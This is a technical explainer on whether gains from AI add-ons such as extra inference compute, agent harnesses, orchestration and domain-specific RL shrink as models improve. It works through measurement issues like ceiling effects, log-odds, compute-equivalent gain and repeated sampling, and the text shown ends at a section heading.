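# Peripheral gains in AI capability: inference compute, orchestration and domain-specific training, and whether their value shrinks as models improve

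## The model and what is built around it

An AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, is a trained model together with the software that runs it. The model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn one stretch of text into another. The software selects the text that goes into the model, carries out the actions specified in the output, and feeds the results back. Developers can improve the system by training a better model, or they can keep the model they have and add to it in ways such as more computation for each question, better software, more copies of the model, extra training in one field, or better tests of its work.

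An improvement that comes from an addition of this kind, and not from a better underlying model, is a peripheral gain. Whatever produces it is an add-on. The question is whether these gains keep their worth as models get better. Next year's model might benefit from an add-on as much as this year's does, or it might do unaided what this year's model can only do with help. ("Shrink" can also mean more than one thing, and the evidence differs between the meanings.)

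The answer matters more than it did a few years ago. Earlier progress came largely from bigger models, more data and more computation in the first stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of progress since January 2025 to later stages of training and to extra computation when the model is used.

### From raw text to a released model

Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of data, much of it text from the internet. The model then learns to predict that text in a stage called pretraining. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as integers. The training program gives the model a sequence of tokens, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands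 of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information but is mainly good at continuing text.

Further training, or post-training, makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may reflect people's preferences or come from an automatic check of a mathematical answer or a piece of code. Many developers also use RL to train models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the answer. A general model is one that has had broad post-training and that its developer releases without tuning it to one customer or field.

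Running a trained model is called inference, and the computation it takes is inference compute, which people usually count in tokens. Developers, often at a different company, build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and content filters.

Many of these products are now agents. An agent works in a loop in which it takes an action, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next action. A model can only do this with a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory rules and control loop that turn it into an agent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says of its coding product that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces the popularity of the formula "agent = model + harness"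 to a series of articles from the software company LangChain in early 2026.

Older work often calls the same thing a "scaffold". Some authors reserve that word for what exists before the model starts, such as instructions and tool descriptions, and use "harness" for the program that then runs the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction because a working harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents during the run. That seems right, so this report uses "harness" for both.

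### One coding task

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes step by step how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request. Suppose a billing program crashes on invoices dated 29 February, and a user pastes the bug report into Codex.

The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, the current working directory and, at the end, the bug report. The model processes the prompt as tokens and generates new ones. Its output includes a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something, in this case to search the code for the date calculation. The harness runs the search, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The model keeps no memory between queries, so the harness must supply the history each time.

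The model now requests an edit, and the harness makes it. The model then requests a run of the project's tests. One test fails because a second file contains another copy of the old calculation. The harness appends the error message, the model requests a second edit, and this time every test passes. The model writes a closing message with no tool call, and the loop ends.

A long job can exceed a model's context window, the maximum number of input and output tokens combined that the model can handle in one query. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each adds to the history. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

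In the invented example, the repaired code is still wrong because it treats every fourth year as a leap year. The year 2100 is not one, and no test in the project covers that year. Each kind of add-on could catch the mistake in a different way.

| Add-on | What it changes in the invoice task | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Extra inference compute | The model writes much more reasoning before it edits, or makes ten attempts from which the system picks one | Weights and tools |
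| Better harness | A search tool returns every copy of the calculation at once, and a standing instruction requires a check of edge cases | Weights and token budget |
| Further agents | A second instance of the model reviews the edit without having seen the reasoning behind it | Weights |
| Domain-specific RL | Before the task arrives, the developer has trained the model on thousands of similar repairs | Harness and token budget |
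| Better evaluation tools | The test suite gains an invoice dated 2100 | Weights and token budget |

Researchers compare whole systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A coding benchmark might contain several hundred bug reports and score an agent by the share of bugs it fixes, as checked by tests it never sees. An add-on's uplift is the score with the add-on minus the score of the same model without it. If an add-on raises a score from 50% to 60%, its uplift is 10 percentage points, which is a relative gain of 20%.

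### Telling the add-ons apart

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to list "post-training enhancements" in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They grouped them into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the list fits today's systems with some relabelling. Tools and prompts are now parts of a harness, for instance, and choosing among many candidates is largely a way of using inference compute. Davidson and colleagues warned that their categories overlap, and the overlaps have grown since.

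Inference compute and harnesses are the hardest to separate, because a harness that takes more steps also uses more tokens. An experimenter can separate them by raising the token budget with the software fixed, then changing the software with the budget fixed. If a gain disappears once both systems have the same budget, it came from inference compute. Published definitions of a harness are often too broad to allow this separation. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) includes token limits, the creation of sub-agents and even the choice of model. That definition may suit an engineer who has to configure all of these, but it counts almost every gain after training as a harness gain, so it can't be used to study which kinds of gain last.

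Orchestration means dividing a task among several model instances and combining their work. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, lists four conditions for a harness (a loop, tools, active selection of context, and controls that do not rely on the model's cooperation) and notes that multiple agents are not among them. One workable test for orchestration is whether a second instance works from its own context. The reviewer in the invoice task meets this test, but a single agent that shortens its own history and carries on does not. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, similarly describes an orchestrator as managing agents that each run their own harness. Macedo, however, uses "orchestrator" for a program that follows a fixed sequence of steps regardless of what happens.

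Domain-specific RL applies the same method as general RL to a narrower set of tasks, those of one field or product. The difference is one of degree, since general training also includes tasks from particular fields, such as coding. In domain-specific RL, the developer aims at one use and accepts whatever happens to the model's other abilities. One example is Composer 2, a coding model from the company behind the Cursor code editor. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the model's combination of performance and low running cost to specialising entirely in coding.

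With graders, everything depends on what happens to the score. Suppose a team runs the 2100 test once, after the agent has finished, and writes down the result. The team has learned something, but the agent is no better. If the agent sees the failure and tries again, or if a training program uses it to adjust the weights, the same test produces a gain. So evaluation tools yield a peripheral gain only when they guide the work, either during training or during the task. (The software that runs a benchmark also goes by the name "evaluation harness". It scores a task after the end and is a different thing from the harness of an agent.)

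### Two cases on the boundary

General RL for reasoning changes the weights but not the pretraining, so whether it counts as a peripheral gain depends on where the line is drawn. Measured from the base model, it is an addition. Davidson and colleagues treated it that way, and their list of enhancements includes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions through human feedback. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the AI models trained with the most compute, draws the line elsewhere. It applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and RL.

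California's dividing line is more useful for judging whether add-ons keep their value. Users of a general model cannot remove its reasoning training, so an add-on has to improve on the model as released. General RL therefore counts as part of the model, and domain-specific RL as an add-on.

A drawback of this choice is that a new release's improvement may come from better RL on an unchanged base model, and outsiders often cannot tell because many developers disclose little about how they build their most advanced models. Evidence that newer general models no longer need some add-on therefore does not by itself show that better pretraining made it unnecessary. Reasoning training also tends to make models write more tokens before they answer, so a reasoning model's score partly reflects extra inference compute.

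The other difficult case is a model trained inside its maker's own harness. Cursor trained Composer 2 this way, in the same harness as the deployed product and with equivalent tools. The effect is easiest to see in how an agent shortens its history. In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command and the harness sent the model fixed instructions for writing a summary. Composer 2 writes summaries in the middle of its training tasks, and the final reward for a task applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so the model becomes more likely to write summaries that keep the important details. Training has thus moved part of this job from the harness into the weights. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) call this "internalization" in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, and expect the harness to keep supplying access to the outside world, stored state and safety controls.

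Such a pairing complicates the measurement of uplift. Write S(M, H) for the score of model M in harness H, and H₀ for a plain harness. The uplift of H is

S(M, H) − S(M, H₀).

If M was trained in H, this difference reflects both the quality of H and M's familiarity with it. Testing a second model, N, that was not trained in H helps separate the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H adds 12 percentage points to M's score and 4 to N's. About 8 of the 12 points then come from M's familiarity with H, if M and N would otherwise have gained equally from H, which is hard to guarantee. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) uses another check. It trains models with written guidance in the harness and then evaluates them without that guidance, so any remaining benefit must lie in the weights.

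Gains from pairing a model with a harness depend on both, and they may be fragile, because a company that puts a newer general model into its old harness loses the training that fitted the previous model to it. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and continued its pretraining on mostly code data before starting RL. Comparing Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 therefore measures the combined effect of the additional pretraining and RL.

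### Why the answer matters to forecasters, developers and regulators

Forecasters who project the progress of general models and then add the gains from harnesses and other add-ons will count some progress twice if new models absorb those gains. If they ignore add-ons, they will underestimate what people can do with models that are already out. Davidson and colleagues observed in 2023 that forecasting work had paid little attention to anything after pretraining. They proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an add-on's uplift.

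Developers must choose where to put their effort, because months of work on a harness could be largely wasted if the next model release makes it unnecessary. The software engineer Wright (2026), in *Your Agent Is Not the Model*, suspects that smarter models will make some current harness features less useful. Macedo finds it plausible that the competitive advantage will move from the model towards the harness, because a harness fits a particular problem, but calls this a conjecture and leaves testing it to future work.

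California's regulatory threshold counts only training compute, so neither a better harness nor a larger token budget can push a model over it. European Union guidelines generally presume that a modified model is a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Adding a harness doesn't trigger that presumption, because a harness uses no training compute.

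The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Its signatories accept that risk assessment should cover the software around a model and the computing resources available at inference, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. An appendix, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), lists inference compute, scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning among the things evaluators should adapt when they test a model.

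Even a thorough test at release covers only the add-ons that exist by then. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at capability levels below those that now seem dangerous. How large the buffer needs to be depends on how much add-ons developed after release can improve a model, and on whether that improvement grows or shrinks from one generation of models to the next.

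## What it means for a gain to diminish

The claim that the gains from add-ons diminish can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

*Diminishing returns* occur when each further unit of an add-on improves a fixed model's results less than the unit before it. For instance, a tenth reviewer of the same code finds fewer bugs than the first. *Shrinking uplift* occurs when a newer model gains less from the same add-on than an older model does. *Overtaking* occurs when a newer model without the add-on scores higher than an older model with it.

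In this invented example, a developer has extra instances of a model review each bug fix, and tries this with an older and a newer model on the same benchmark.

| Reviewers added | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 55% | 75% |
| 3 | 57% | 77% |

Returns diminish on both models, since the first, second and third reviewers add 10, 5 and 2 points. The newer model has also overtaken the older one, scoring 60% alone against the older model's 57% with three reviewers. But uplift has not shrunk, because three reviewers add 17 points to either model. A developer who concluded from the overtaking that reviewers had become useless, and removed them, would lose those 17 points.

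Uplift can also shrink without newer models overtaking older agents. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compares the best available coding agents with the strongest models in a minimal harness. On the benchmark SWE-bench, the advantage from elaborate harnesses peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and has narrowed since, which looks like shrinking uplift. Yet historically, even the newest model in a minimal harness had not matched the previous generation's best agent.

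Evidence on diminishing returns does not answer either of the other two questions. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) had AI agents improve another model through post-training and tracked that model's benchmark scores against the tokens the agents used. An agent that drew on earlier experience used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the baseline agent. Each extra point took an average of 3.7 million tokens on school mathematics and 0.9 million on short programming problems, with most of the gain coming early. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, about 14 million more tokens yielded one more solved problem, which is within the noise. A more capable agent might still have made better use of those tokens.

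Someone setting a token budget needs to know about diminishing returns. Shrinking uplift matters to a developer deciding whether to reuse a harness with the next model, and to a forecaster who wants to add harness gains to a projection for future models. Overtaking matters most to people who depend on an older model or worry about one, such as a regulator considering a model whose weights anyone can download.

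### Scores near the ceiling

The uplifts in the reviewer example were easy to compare because neither model came close to a perfect score. A model that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points from any add-on. If an add-on gave an older model 20 points and gives this one 5, the gain may be smaller only because there were fewer points left to gain.

There are two common corrections. Write s₀ for the score without the add-on and s₁ for the score with it, both as fractions. The share of failures removed is the uplift divided by the room that was left:

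(s₁ − s₀) / (1 − s₀).

The other correction uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so that a score of 90% means odds of 9. The change in log-odds is

ln[s₁ / (1 − s₁)] − ln[s₀ / (1 − s₀)].

Suppose an add-on raises an older model's success rate from 40% to 60% and a newer one's from 90% to 95%. The older model's odds of success go from 0.67 to 1.5, a factor of 2.25, whose natural logarithm is 0.81. The newer model's odds go from 9 to 19, a factor of 2.11, whose natural logarithm is 0.75.

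| Unit | Older model, 40% to 60% | Newer model, 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 5 |
| Share of failures removed | 33% | 50% |
| Change in log-odds | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Depending on the unit, the uplift has fallen by three quarters, risen by half or hardly changed.

The right unit depends on how the add-on works and what the user wants to know. If a reviewer catches the same proportion of wrong answers whichever model produced them, the share of failures removed is a suitable unit. If the add-on acts like a fixed increase in ability, log-odds fit better. A standard model in educational testing sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the person's ability minus the question's difficulty, so a fixed increase in ability shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every question. A benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, so its overall score follows this rule only roughly. A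 company that processes 1,000 invoices has good reason to count in percentage points, because the add-on completes 200 more invoices with the older model and only 50 more with the newer one.

Statisticians have long dealt with the same problem in medicine. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) calls a difference between groups "removable" if changing the scale makes it disappear. One of its examples is lung cancer. Compared with non-smokers who had no exposure to asbestos, smokers had 21.7 times the risk, exposed non-smokers 10.2 times and exposed smokers 43.1 times. If the two risks multiplied, the last figure would be about 221, and if they added, about 31. The combined effect is therefore much smaller than expected on the multiplicative scale and slightly larger than expected on the additive scale. Biological knowledge can rarely settle which scale is right.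 But the researchers behind the data wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking, and for that purpose the absolute number of cases mattered.

Changing the scale cannot remove a reversal of sign. In another of their examples, one type of hormone therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (1.54 times) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67 times). Something similar may happen with harnesses. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that for capable models, adding hand-designed structure such as search trees to a plain coding agent has a poor and often negative return. If the same structure helps weaker models, then where the return is negative, its uplift has shrunk whichever unit is used to measure it.

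The corrections also can't restore information that a benchmark failed to collect. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulates people taking a test that gets increasingly easy for them. The rank correlation that measured how well the test ordered the top fifth fell from 0.545 when almost nobody had a perfect score to 0.276 when a quarter of the people did. Switching to a different scale made almost no difference, because no scale can distinguish people who gave identical answers.

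AI benchmarks have the same problem. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, a score of 95% means only ten failures. If the runs with and without the add-on are independent, the standard error on the newer model's change in log-odds is about 0.40, against 0.20 for the older model, so the true uplift could easily have halved or grown by 40%. Faulty tasks add to the problem by lowering the highest achievable score. If 8 of the 200 tasks reject correct answers, that score is 96%, and an add-on that takes a model from 90% to 95% has removed five sixths of the failures it could remove. The best remedy is a harder benchmark on which both models get middling scores. Without one, it is hard to interpret a narrowing gap such as the one on SWE-bench, and the UK AI Security Institute itself lists benchmark saturation among the possible causes.

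### Converting a gain into training compute

Log-odds make scores on one benchmark easier to compare, but they can't show whether 10 points in mathematics are worth more than 10 points in coding. The compute-equivalent gain was meant to solve this problem, and Davidson and colleagues applied it to enhancements of each of their five types.

A model trained with compute C scores p on its own and p* with the enhancement. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is an estimate of the training compute a model would need to reach p* without it. Ideally, all the models belong to one family and use their training compute as efficiently as possible.

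Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they had to find C′ in other people's data. They often found a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound. In one study, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a second model trained as a verifier picked the best. This beat a version with 175 billion weights that had no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's gain was more than 26.

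Where no such pair existed, they drew a curve through the scores of unaided models. A later study improved the verifier by having people check each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, which raised the score by 8 points. In the same study, using about 200 times as much training compute raised the score by 20 points. If the score rises by equal amounts for equal multiples of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

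| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of pretraining compute | Cost per use, as multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
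| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on school mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science; over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | 1 |

Enhancements typically improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. Their one-time cost was usually below 1% of the cost of pretraining. The cost per use varied much more. Several of the large gains came from enhancements that made each answer many times more expensive, so those gains were partly due to extra inference compute.

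These figures are dated, because most come from models of 2020 to 2023, such as GPT-3 and PaLM. Some of the enhancements, including step-by-step reasoning and training to follow instructions, are now standard in general models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still cited the review for a gain of about five times at less than 1% of the pretraining compute.

More recent estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that reasoning training and longer thinking together give a gain of about ten times, within a range of 1 to 100. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements as a whole add a factor of three each year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in a version since replaced, called for a new round of safety testing when a model's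 effective compute had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it had no metric for their effect.

### Where the conversion breaks down

The factor depends heavily on the task. Davidson and colleagues kept the highest result on each benchmark unless they had a specific reason to reject it, and they warned that the original researchers may have picked benchmarks that suited their methods. They also made a second estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, using a different family of models. The gain was only 1.2 to 2 on seven of the eight datasets, and the calculation failed on the eighth because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The first estimate had used PaLM models, some of which had too little training data for their size, so extra compute improved them less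 than it should have. This made prompting look better.

A large factor can mean either that the add-on is very good or that extra training does little for the task. Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific text that also took a majority vote among its own answers, is the extreme case. A straight-line fit estimated its gain at a factor of 6 on one mathematics benchmark and 1,200,000 on a harder one. Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausible. They gave no figure for many agents because some tasks are impossible for a bare model of any size.

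The shape of the scaling curve matters too. Benchmark scores can't rise in a straight line for ever, and an S-shaped curve is more realistic. On the simplest such curve, log-odds rise by a fixed amount b for every tenfold increase in training compute. An add-on that changes the log-odds by Δ then has a compute-equivalent gain of

G = 10^(Δ/b).

On this curve, then, compute-equivalent gain is the log-odds correction in different units. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos fitted a curve of this kind to scores on the coding benchmark HumanEval and found b to be about 1.16. With that slope, the invented add-on would be equivalent to 5.0 times as much compute for the older model, which it took from 40% to 60%, and 4.4 times as much for the newer model, which it took from 90% to 95%. Near the ceiling, however, a few lucky answers can change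 the factor a great deal, and the estimate of b comes from a handful of models by different developers.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate a curve of the scores that a given amount of pretraining compute can reach with the post-training methods of the day. It also examines how stable that curve is over time. If better post-training moves the curve, a factor calculated from last year's curve is out of date.

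An add-on's value may also depend on the size of the model. Davidson and colleagues noted that chain-of-thought prompting usually helped larger models more, which is the opposite of shrinking uplift, and they avoided extrapolating any of their factors to larger models. For training methods, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single factor with a function f(C) of training compute. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of the same research, two innovations whose benefit grows with scale account for 91% of the efficiency gains extrapolated to the 2025 frontier. If an add-on's uplift were described by such a function, it would be shrinking, in compute units, wherever f(C) fell as C rose. Nobody seems to have measured this for a broad set of add-ons.

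A gain from an add-on is usually much narrower than a gain from better training, even when both are worth the same multiple of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said AI companies often find training improvements worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times and once in a while 10 times. An add-on worth 5 to 20 times the compute would rank with the rarest of these by size. But Epoch AI measures training improvements by how well a model predicts text in general, whereas an add-on's factor usually comes from a single benchmark on which it does well, such as a mathematics test.

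### Adding up several enhancements

Multiplying the gain factors of five add-ons used together almost certainly overstates their combined gain, because add-ons often fix the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain was much lower than the product but had too little data to say how much lower.

Lifland and colleagues, working on risk assessments for SaferAI, tried to estimate how much the add-ons of later years would improve a fixed model. They were concerned about models whose weights are published or stolen, because such models stay available while people keep inventing better add-ons for them. Their estimate bears on overtaking, but it doesn't directly show whether newer models gain less from add-ons.

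They extended the earlier list of enhancements and lowered many of the factors to fit an "average task". Web browsing, for example, went from 20 to 8 because it mainly helps with answering questions. Then they discounted for overlap between enhancements. They valued chain-of-thought prompting at a factor of 3 and prompts with solved examples at 26. When the two were used together, they counted chain-of-thought prompting as only the square root of 3, for a combined factor of 45.

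To combine the five types, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest, raised them to the powers 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on, and multiplied the results. By late 2023 their totals were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying these totals directly would give a combined factor of about 860 million, but the shrinking exponents reduce it to about 45,000.

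The combined factor had grown roughly tenfold a year. That rate depends on the constant of 0.6, which Lifland and colleagues called arbitrary. A constant of 0.3 gives about fourfold growth a year, and 0.8 gives about fortyfold. Part of the growth also comes from rising spending on inference rather than better methods.

They acknowledged these problems, and one of their own examples suggests that the combined factor of 45,000 is too high. They thought it practically impossible for any set of enhancements to make GPT-2, a 2019 model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, and concluded that the gain for GPT-2 on that task must be below 10,000. The combined factor therefore can't apply to every model and task. They judged that compute-equivalent gain had "serious flaws", especially over long periods, and tentatively recommended that future work concentrate on trends in raw performance.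 Their most useful proposal may be to run experiments that combine many enhancements on a fixed model.

### How long a lead lasts

If general models keep improving, one will eventually outperform almost any older model with a fixed add-on. Compute-equivalent gain is a flawed measure, but it can be used to estimate roughly when that will happen.

Let C be the effective training compute of a model at the frontier today, meaning its actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. With an add-on worth a factor G, the model performs like one with compute G × C. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor r each year, a new model released t years from now has C × r^t. The new model draws level when r^t = G, so the lead time is

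t = ln G / ln r.

With G = 10 and r = 10, the lead lasts one year. At the same pace, it lasts about 8 months if the add-on is worth a factor of 5 and about 16 months if it is worth a factor of 20. Each doubling of G adds only 3.6 months.

Setting r at 10 roughly matches recent history. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* put the growth of training compute at about 4.5 times a year and the gain from better training algorithms at about 3 times, which multiply to 13.5. The algorithmic figure is disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly 3 to 4 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the expected gain at about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. That estimate concerns the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and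 progress at the frontier may be slower. If the 80% interval did apply at the frontier, and training compute grew 4.5 times a year, a tenfold add-on would give a lead of 4 to 13 months.

Above all, the formula assumes that the newer model is used without the add-on. In practice, its users can often add the same harness or reviewers on the first day, which leaves the older model with no lead. The add-on still has value, because the formula assumes it is worth the same factor G in compute on every model. Its uplift therefore never shrinks, even though every lead ends when the formula predicts. A short lead time is not evidence that the uplift is shrinking.

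How long a lead lasts also depends on what r includes. If new general models already include each year's post-training improvements, and those are worth the further factor of 3 that Anthropic informally estimated, then growth is about 30 times a year and a tenfold lead lasts 8 months instead of 12. The lead is measured from the older model's release, so a harness that takes four months to build has lost four months of its lead before anyone uses it. However, new models are released at intervals, so the lead lasts until the first release good enough to close it.

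The add-on itself may keep improving. If people make the add-ons for the older model better by a factor g each year, the lead time becomes

t = ln G / (ln r − ln g).

If G and r are 10 and g is 4, the low end of the range from Lifland and colleagues, the lead lasts two and a half years. If g is 10, their central estimate, the older model never falls behind, and if g is 40, it pulls steadily further ahead of newer models. Neither pattern can continue for long, because there are limits to what add-ons could do for a model like GPT-2. But the calculation shows that a fixed add-on and a steadily improving one can lead to very different forecasts.

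Finally, G and r have to refer to the same task. General progress of ten times a year might bring little improvement in a specialised field, so an add-on for that field would keep its advantage for longer. For some tasks, no amount of training compute can replace the add-on. Lifland and colleagues note that even a future GPT-6 without internet access would probably struggle to beat GPT-4 with internet access on tasks that require taking actions online.

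## Extra computation at inference

The simplest add-on is a larger token budget for each task. It needs no training and often no new software, but its cost recurs with every use. So it matters how soon extra tokens stop helping a given model, and whether better models benefit less from them.

### How a system uses extra tokens

A model can write a longer chain of thought before it answers. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so later steps can build on written intermediate results, and the model has a chance to correct earlier mistakes. Many reasoning models have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, that controls roughly how much they write.

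A system can also give the model the same prompt many times. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. The system then needs a way to choose among them, such as a majority vote, a second model that scores each answer, or an automatic test.

Search methods branch partway through a solution instead of starting again each time. The game-playing program AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which considers possible next moves, uses a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are, and explores the promising ones further. "Tree of thoughts" applies the same idea to language models. The model proposes several next steps in its reasoning, rates them and continues from the best. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson, found that accuracy with tree of thoughts rose roughly with the logarithm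 of the number of steps explored.

In revision, the model tries to improve its earlier answer. The coding agent in the invoice task did this after a test failed and the harness passed back the error message. A harness can also just ask the model to reconsider, but then the model has to find the mistake without help.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that several families of models did better on mathematics and coding questions with independent attempts than with revision, even though revision lets a model use its earlier answers. They considered three explanations: independent attempts benefit from the step that combines the answers, long contexts hurt performance, or a model that sees its previous answers explores less. Reduced exploration seemed to matter considerably more than the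 other two.

### When at least one attempt is right

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Coverage, which researchers often write as pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of k attempts is right, even if nobody can tell which one. The table gives coverage for 100 attempts.

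| Success rate of one attempt | Coverage with 100 attempts | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2.0% | 2 points | 2% |
| 2% | 86.7% | 85 points | 86% |
| 20% | Almost 100% | 80 points | Almost 100% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 10 points | Almost 100% |

As a model gets better at a task, the gain from making 100 attempts instead of one starts small, grows large, and then shrinks again. It peaks at about 95 percentage points, when a single attempt succeeds 4.5% of the time. With ten attempts, the gain peaks at about 70 points, at a single-attempt success rate of 23%. Whether the gain shrinks from one model to the next therefore depends on the older model's single-attempt success rate.

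The decline on the right of the curve is purely a ceiling effect. The share of failures that extra computation removes never falls as the model improves.

With a fixed model, each attempt adds less coverage than the one before, whatever the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the k-th attempt adds p(1 − p)^(k−1). At a success rate of 2%, the first attempt adds 2 percentage points and the hundredth adds 0.27.

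A benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, so its coverage is found by applying the formula to each task and averaging the results. Putting the average success rate into the formula gives too high a figure, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. Suppose a model solves half the tasks about 40% of the time and the other half 0.02% of the time. Its average success rate is 20%, for which the formula predicts nearly full coverage after 100 attempts. The actual coverage is 51%, because the model solves only about 2% of the harder tasks in that many attempts.

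Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested this on 128 mathematics problems with Pythia, an older family of open models. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. Across the whole set, improvement was much slower and followed a power law,

−ln(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. If b were 0.3, for instance, it would take ten times as many attempts to halve the left-hand side, and ten times as many again to halve it once more. The slow improvement comes from a small number of problems with extremely low success rates, which make up most of what is left once the model has solved the others. The benefit of sampling therefore depends on how many nearly impossible tasks a benchmark contains, and an average score doesn't reveal that.

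### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that attempts are independent once the task is fixed. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured the dependence between attempts at the same problem in published logs and found it close to zero, so the assumption seems reasonable for plain repeated sampling.

The assumption that attempts are independent is less reasonable for other methods. Branches of a search tree share their first steps, and a revised answer depends on the answer before it. If a system chooses tokens without randomness, later attempts may be copies of the first.

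Pooling attempts across tasks also makes them look correlated, because a failure suggests that the task is hard and that the next attempt will fail too. Bay and Yearick prove that under this kind of correlation, the formula gives an upper limit on coverage. The correlation also makes repeated attempts less informative about a model's average score. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand attempts measure that average about as precisely as ten independent ones.

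If the model makes the same mistake on every attempt, for example because an ambiguous bug report misleads it, p and coverage are both zero, even if the attempts are independent. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) calls such cases blind spots and notes that neither more samples nor better judging can remove them. A better model might remove them, and extra attempts would then begin to help.

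### Choosing the right attempt

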